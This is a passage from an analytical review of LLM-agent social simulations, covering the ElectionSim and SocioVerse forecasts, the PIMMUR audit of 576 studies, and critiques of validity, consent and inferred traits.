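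Shiping Tang, a Fudan political scientist and coauthor of both papers, made a separate forecast for 2024 with a traditional agent-based model. The forecast put Trump's chances above 60%, according to Pekingnology's *Tang Shiping predicts Trump "highly likely" to win*. ElectionSim also compares its method with an earlier model of this kind for six states in 2020. Both methods correctly predicted all six winners, with vote-share errors of 4.4 points for ElectionSim and 4.8 for the older model.

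### What the language model adds to the election forecast

The traits in the prompt include party and ideology. Republicans in the United States usually vote for the Republican candidate, so predicting their votes doesn't require a language model. When the researchers removed the party label in the test on individuals, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the voting questions fell from 80.3% to 74.7%. Removing ideology lowered it only to 79.7%. But they removed only one label at a time, and a person's ideology reveals much about their party. They also did not compare the model with a rule that predicts everyone will vote for their own party's candidate.

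The ablation for whole states is more informative. With Qwen, the results were:

| Agents | Contests with the right winner | Error in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Random users from the pool | 51% | 38.3 points |
| Users matched to each state's population | 84% | 7.8 points |
| The same, with their posts | 90% | 7.1 points |

Biden won 26 of the 51 contests, or 51%, so he probably won nearly every state in the simulation that used the random sample. Almost all of the improvement in vote share comes from the sampling, which supplies the simulation with the number of Democrats and Republicans in each state. A simple calculation from those party shares might do about as well, but neither paper includes one.

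The value of the posts is less certain. In SocioVerse's ablation on battleground states, adding the posts raised Llama's accuracy from 53% to 73% but left Qwen's and GPT-4o-mini's at 80%. It reduced the error in vote share for all three models. GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 5.2 to 3.9 points, whereas in ElectionSim the posts had raised it from 5.2 to 5.6. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they conclude that both the sampling and the posts are important.

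The questionnaire raises another doubt because none of its 49 questions asks the agent whom it will vote for. The only item under "voting behavior" reads "ORDER OF MAJOR PARTY CANDIDATE NAMES", with the options "Democrat first" and "Republican first". In the original survey, this item appears to have recorded the order in which respondents heard the names. The researchers presumably counted the party an agent put first as its vote, but neither paper explains how they calculated the vote shares.

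ElectionSim overestimated Biden's share in five of the six states in the comparison with the older model. Zhang and colleagues suspect a bias in the language model. The prompt may have contributed, since it associates Trump with an "assertive communication style" and "strict immigration policies" but Biden's campaign with "unity and healing".

A simulation can also predict the winner correctly while misrepresenting people's opinions. Across the whole questionnaire, simulated answers were more concentrated on a few options than real respondents' answers. Llama was the worst of three models at predicting state results but came closest to the real distribution of answers. That distribution matters more than the state results to a researcher who wants to test survey questions on simulated people.

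### Reactions to ChatGPT

SocioVerse's second experiment was meant to predict how an audience would receive the news of ChatGPT's release. The researchers identified Rednote users interested in technology as the potential audience and drew 20,000 agents with the same mix of gender, age, education and consumption level. The agents rated 18 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Three statements covered each of six dimensions: awareness, perceived risks, perceived benefits, trust, fairness and acceptance. One statement was "ChatGPT may reduce human thinking ability and creativity."

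No real users had filled in this questionnaire, so the researchers used simulated answers as the "ground truth" for comparison. They selected the audience members who had mentioned ChatGPT in their posts, turned them into agents too, and had the same language model answer for them.

They measured the match in two ways. One is the normalized root mean square error (NRMSE), the typical gap between simulated and reference scores. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q:

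KL = Σ P(k) · log(P(k) / Q(k)), summed over all categories k

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The table shows the results together with those of the third experiment, on household spending. Lower is better throughout:

| Model | ChatGPT: KL | ChatGPT: NRMSE | Spending: KL | Spending: NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70b | 0.668 | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
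| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.383 | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.263 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.195 | 0.114 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.196 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.051 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the ChatGPT results that the models "accurately predict public trends and opinions". The experiment can't support that, because it compares a language model with itself. A model that gave the same answers for every profile would get a perfect score. Llama's poor result might mean that its answers depended more on the differences between users.

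To prevent leakage, the researchers used only posts from before ChatGPT's release. But all six models had learned about ChatGPT in training, and the agents had to rate statements such as "Many people around me use ChatGPT", which nobody could have agreed with before the release. The researchers warn that the agents were generally more conservative than the reference group, and that GPT-4o-mini's answers on fairness and acceptance may reflect its being an OpenAI product. If they applied the date limit to the reference group too, its answers didn't draw on what those users had written about ChatGPT. Labeling the stance of the users' posts about ChatGPT would have allowed a comparison with opinions they actually expressed.

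### Household spending in China

The third experiment does have real data for comparison, from a National Bureau of Statistics of China survey of about 160,000 households on their income and spending. SocioVerse drew 16,000 agents from the Rednote pool in proportion to the populations of 31 regions and asked them about their monthly spending in eight categories, such as food and clothing.

The researchers knew only the average income in each region, so they generated individual incomes from a log-normal distribution for the lower 90% of earners and a Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail, for the top 10%. This gave each agent a plausible income for its region, and income largely determines what people can spend.

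Llama came closest to the official figures, although it had done worst on the ChatGPT task. All models were more accurate for the ten regions with the largest economies than for the country as a whole. Apart from the small "others" category, they did best on daily necessities and worst on housing. The NRMSE for housing was 0.052 for Llama and between 0.102 and 0.120 for the four other models with published results by category. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SocioVerse can reproduce individuals' spending habits, "especially in developed regions", but the official figures they used are averages and don't show how any individual spends.

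The questionnaire's answer choices also reveal much of the answer. Agents choose one of five ranges, and the actual national average falls in the middle range for seven of the eight categories and just below it for the eighth. For food, the middle range is 651 to 800 yuan a month, and the average was 7,983 yuan a year, or 665 a month, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2023*.

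If every agent always chose the middle option, and each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the resulting shares of spending would have a KL divergence of about 0.003 from the official national ones, compared with 0.016 for Llama and more for every other model. The previous year's shares, published in *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2022* (2023), are even closer, with a divergence of about 0.001, since no category's share changed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

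These figures are not directly comparable with SocioVerse's, because the researchers scored each region separately and spending differs between regions. The spending gap between rich and poor regions would be a better test, because a constant answer can't reproduce it but agents who respond sensibly to their income and surroundings should. The published scores are averages over the regions, so they don't show whether the agents got that gap right.

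## Whether the simulations are valid

The central claim of the lab's survey is that LLM agents can, "in appropriate settings", "accurately simulate responses from corresponding individuals". Mou and colleagues don't specify which settings are appropriate, but they expect the agents to help researchers understand and predict human reactions, and simulated societies to support decisions in policy-making and "social management". A simulation is valid to the degree that it supports the conclusions researchers draw from it about real people, so one that is good enough for trying out a questionnaire may be useless for choosing a policy.

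### Testing a simulated person or society

The survey's December 2024 preprint has sections on evaluation, datasets and trends but none on validity. Mou and colleagues divide tests of individual agents into static and interactive ones, as do Li and Tao (2026) in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. In a static test, the agent answers set questions, and human or LLM judges rate how well the answers suit the character. Alternatively, researchers score a personality test or compare the agent's wording with a reference text. In an interactive test, researchers put the agent into a conversation or game with explicit rules and measure how well it does.

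Researchers usually judge a scenario simulation by the result of its task. They can evaluate a simulated society at the micro level, by comparing simulated individuals with real ones, or at the macro level, by comparing the collective result with the real one. HiSim's developers evaluated it at both levels.

Li and Tao object that most existing tests reward fluent and consistent text. An agent can score well even if its preferences shift when someone rewords the prompt.

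Mou and colleagues concede in passing that a profile listing only name, age and gender can leave out deeper context, that profiles written by a language model need human supervision, and that the quality of a simulated individual depends heavily on which memories the program retrieves. They also acknowledge the trade-off between detail and scale, the interference from the model's role as an assistant, and the lack of interaction in ElectionSim. They don't discuss how these weaknesses combine when thousands of agents run together.

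### The argument from a matching result

Wei's group wants simulated societies to serve as a "digital experiment field". That use depends on four claims:

1. A language model answers like the person in its description.
2. Agents that answer like people also interact like people.
3. If the collective result matches the real one, the simulation has the underlying process right.
4. The simulation can therefore show what would happen under changed conditions.

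The silicon-sampling studies found that language models answer like the people described to them on some questions and for some groups. But Li and Tao point out that many ways of deciding can produce equally plausible text. Suppose an agent playing a shop owner explains convincingly why she opposes a new tax. Her answer may follow from her finances, from a stereotype about shop owners, or from the wording of the question. Only an answer based on her finances would change sensibly if the tax were halved.

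According to Li and Tao, fine-tuning an agent on stories and dialogues may improve how it describes its motives without making it act on them. This concern applies to the lab's identity modules, which were trained on dialogues written by ChatGPT.

A matching total is also weaker evidence than it seems, because individual errors can cancel out. In this invented example, a town has 100 young and 100 older voters, and a simulation predicts their votes in a referendum:

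| | Young voters in favor | Older voters in favor | Everyone votes | Half the young voters, chosen at random, stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 80 | 20 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Simulation | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |

The predicted total is exactly right, although at least 60 of the 200 simulated voters hold the wrong opinion. Once turnout changes, the forecast is off by ten points. Comparing the two age groups separately would have revealed the error.

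Even if a simulation produced correct figures for every group, that would not show how the opinions arose. In HiSim, for example, the average attitude may follow the real trend because agents persuade one another or because the core users all read the same news. The effect of some users leaving the platform would depend on which explanation is right.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines whether group behavior among LLM agents really arises from their interaction. The name stands for six requirements:

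- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another, for example in background, values or personality.
- **Interaction:** they respond to what other agents do, not to a summary such as "ten others chose A".
- **Memory:** they retain what happened in earlier rounds.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't tell them to show the behavior under study.
- **Unawareness:** the model can't work out which experiment it is in.
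- **Realism:** the researchers compare the result with data on humans, not only with a theoretical model.

The last requirement addresses a wider complaint that validation in this field is weak. Larooij and Törnberg had already made this complaint in their 2025 critical review, which the auditors cite.

The auditors developed the requirements from 39 papers, 35 of which failed at least one. They then searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026. Three language models screened the 2,575 results, and their majority decision matched that of human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled records. This left 350 papers containing 576 separate studies.

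Of these studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. The percentages exclude missing information, so the 91.1% presumably refers to about 157 studies, not all 576. The auditors expect the true failure rates to be higher, since researchers who don't report a safeguard probably didn't use it.

To test whether agents would be unaware of the experiment, the auditors showed six language models the original prompts and asked them to name it. The models named it correctly in 65.2% of cases. They also classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents toward the expected result.

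The 39 papers included three of the lab's systems, the fake-news model FPS, and OASIS, the platform on which the lab tested EcoLANG:

| System | Profile | Interaction | Memory | Minimal control | Unawareness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSim | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AgentSense | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| ElectionSim | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
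| FPS | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| OASIS | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

HiSim thus did better than most of the field. The auditors list its goal as "echo chambers", so its failure on minimal control matters most for the experiment in which Mou and colleagues tried to break up an echo chamber.

A simulation can pass without being accurate. Realism requires a comparison with human data but not a good result, so HiSim passes despite its weak results for individual users. Some failures are also less serious than others. ElectionSim's lack of interaction does little harm to a survey of independent voters. Its failure on unawareness is hard to interpret, because real respondents also know they are taking a survey, and a model may be able to name an experiment when asked even if that knowledge didn't affect its earlier answers.

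The auditors reran five experiments, though not HiSim, to test whether the flaws change results. One was FPS, whose original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should too. In an earlier version of the audit, removing this instruction lowered the share of agents that believed the fake news from 56% to 33%.

In another rerun, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original researchers had told them to repeat it "as accurately as possible" and found that the agents preserved the message well. When the rerun left those words out, the message became more distorted.

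The auditors changed only one instruction in these two experiments, which makes them convincing evidence that the prompt caused part of the result. They don't show that the new result is closer to human behavior. People show confirmation bias, so an agent without it may be less realistic. The auditors accept that researchers may program a human trait into agents when specifying it is part of the study's purpose. Researchers who do this could not then present the trait as a discovery.

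Two other reruns replaced stated facts with conversation. In one, agents who had to infer their peers' opinions from a discussion followed the majority less often than agents who received a list of answers. In the other, groups of three were less likely to settle into the pattern that balance theory predicts, in which, for example, the enemy of an enemy is a friend. The auditors changed several things at once in these reruns, so it is harder to tell which change mattered.

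### The environment around the agents

Li and Tao's second objection would apply even to perfectly humanlike agents. Much of what people do depends on what they get to see and what institutions allow, reward or punish. For example, a different recommendation algorithm may make the same users more or less polarized. A simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages can represent such a change only by describing it in the prompt.

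They therefore propose a general model in which these influences are explicit. In simplified form, each step of a simulation works like this:

1. A visibility rule determines what each agent i observes, o_i(t).
2. A scheduler selects the agents that may act.
3. Each selected agent draws an action from its language model P_i, given the observation and its mental state m_i(t), which includes its beliefs and memories: a_i(t) ~ P_i(· | o_i(t), m_i(t)).
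4. The agents' mental states change in response.
5. A transition rule Tr changes the environment e and the network g, given outside events c and all agents' actions a: (e(t+1), g(t+1)) ~ Tr(· | e(t), g(t), c(t), a(t)).

The model also includes a distribution of starting conditions and a reward function for incentives and penalties. A better language model improves the agents' actions, but a simulation can still go wrong if it misrepresents who sees what, who acts when, or what the agents believe at the start.

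HiSim shows the problem with starting conditions because it gives its core users the triggering event as background information, while real people hear of an event at different times, and some never do. Li and Tao also question the size of the simulation, since a small subgroup or a few prominent accounts can set off a cascade that a sample of 1,000 users misses. They credit HiSim's mix of LLM agents and formulas as an explicit attempt to balance detail and scale.

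Their criticism of ElectionSim is milder. Iterative proportional fitting avoids the implausible combinations of traits that come from drawing each one independently. But two populations with identical demographics may still hold different beliefs and respond differently to persuasion.

Li and Tao suggest three kinds of test. Agents should react sensibly to constraints and incentives. A deliberate change to the environment should move the collective result in a stable and consistent direction. A conclusion such as "intervention A works better than B" should hold when the random seed changes or the prompt is paraphrased. The last test is the most important for HiSim's echo-chamber experiment, because the differences between its interventions were small and changing the model's temperature had a large effect on other HiSim results.

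The proposal remains untested. Li and Tao run no experiments with their model and acknowledge that using it doesn't guarantee validity. Writing out every rule could also bring back the rigidity of older agent-based models, with the LLM only narrating a fixed outcome. They reply that leaving the rules out hides the assumptions in the prompts and the order of turns, where nobody can check them.

### The case for simulation

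Anthis and colleagues defended LLM social simulations as "a promising research method" in a 2025 position paper. Li and Tao cite it for the view that the main obstacle is making individual agents accurate, and that sufficiently humanlike agents would produce realistic collective behavior.

Which side is right depends on the kind of simulation. In questionnaires like those of ElectionSim and SocioVerse, the agents don't interact, so the simulation needs only accurate agents in the right proportions. HiSim also needs realistic links between users and a realistic flow of news.

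Recent comparisons with real respondents only partly support the defenders. Adding a country label brought simulated answers to the European Social Survey much closer to the real ones, but samples generated with GPT 5.4 still differed from human ones. Two "humanlike" systems can still differ in which groups they get wrong, so a good result on one survey doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

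The audit includes an encouraging case in which removing the flaws made the simulation more realistic instead of making the effect disappear. In an experiment on how social networks grow, the original researchers told each new agent how many friends the others had. The auditors instead gave the agents varied personalities and let them talk and form impressions. In an earlier version of the paper, the resulting distribution of friendships was closer to the one observed on Twitter.

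Some of the remaining problems may also have technical solutions. The auditors suggest using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, because those texts should not describe experiments that social scientists devised later. Similarly, tests on past elections would be more convincing if the model's training data ended before the election, because the model could not have learned the result.

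The strongest practical argument is that errors do more harm in some uses than in others. A wrong prediction does little harm when researchers use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before a survey, because real people will still answer the final version. An official who uses a simulation to choose between policies may get no such correction. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns of policies that succeed with compliant agents but fail with real people.

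### Consent, inferred traits and social management

Simulation avoids some of the ethical risks of human experiments, because researchers can study reactions to toxic posts without exposing real users to them. But ElectionSim and SocioVerse still depend on real people's posts, and posting in public doesn't imply consent to being simulated as a voter.

The traits SocioVerse infers are more sensitive than the posts, because they include religion, party and ideology, which many people choose not to disclose. Its public release pairs the IDs of a million X users with inferred labels. A wrong label has little effect on a statistical total, where errors may cancel out, but it can harm the person it describes. Accurate labels are also risky, because they could help someone find members of a political or religious minority. The simulations depend far more on the distribution of these traits than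 on links to identifiable accounts.

The survey's reference to "social management" raises the separate question of how simulations are used. Mou and colleagues used HiSim to look for ways to break up echo chambers, but a government or platform could use the same kind of experiment to look for ways to weaken a protest movement.

Inaccurate simulations are still dangerous because officials can act on a wrong forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that language models are worse at simulating minority opinions, so a simulation may be least accurate about the people with the most to lose from decisions based on it.
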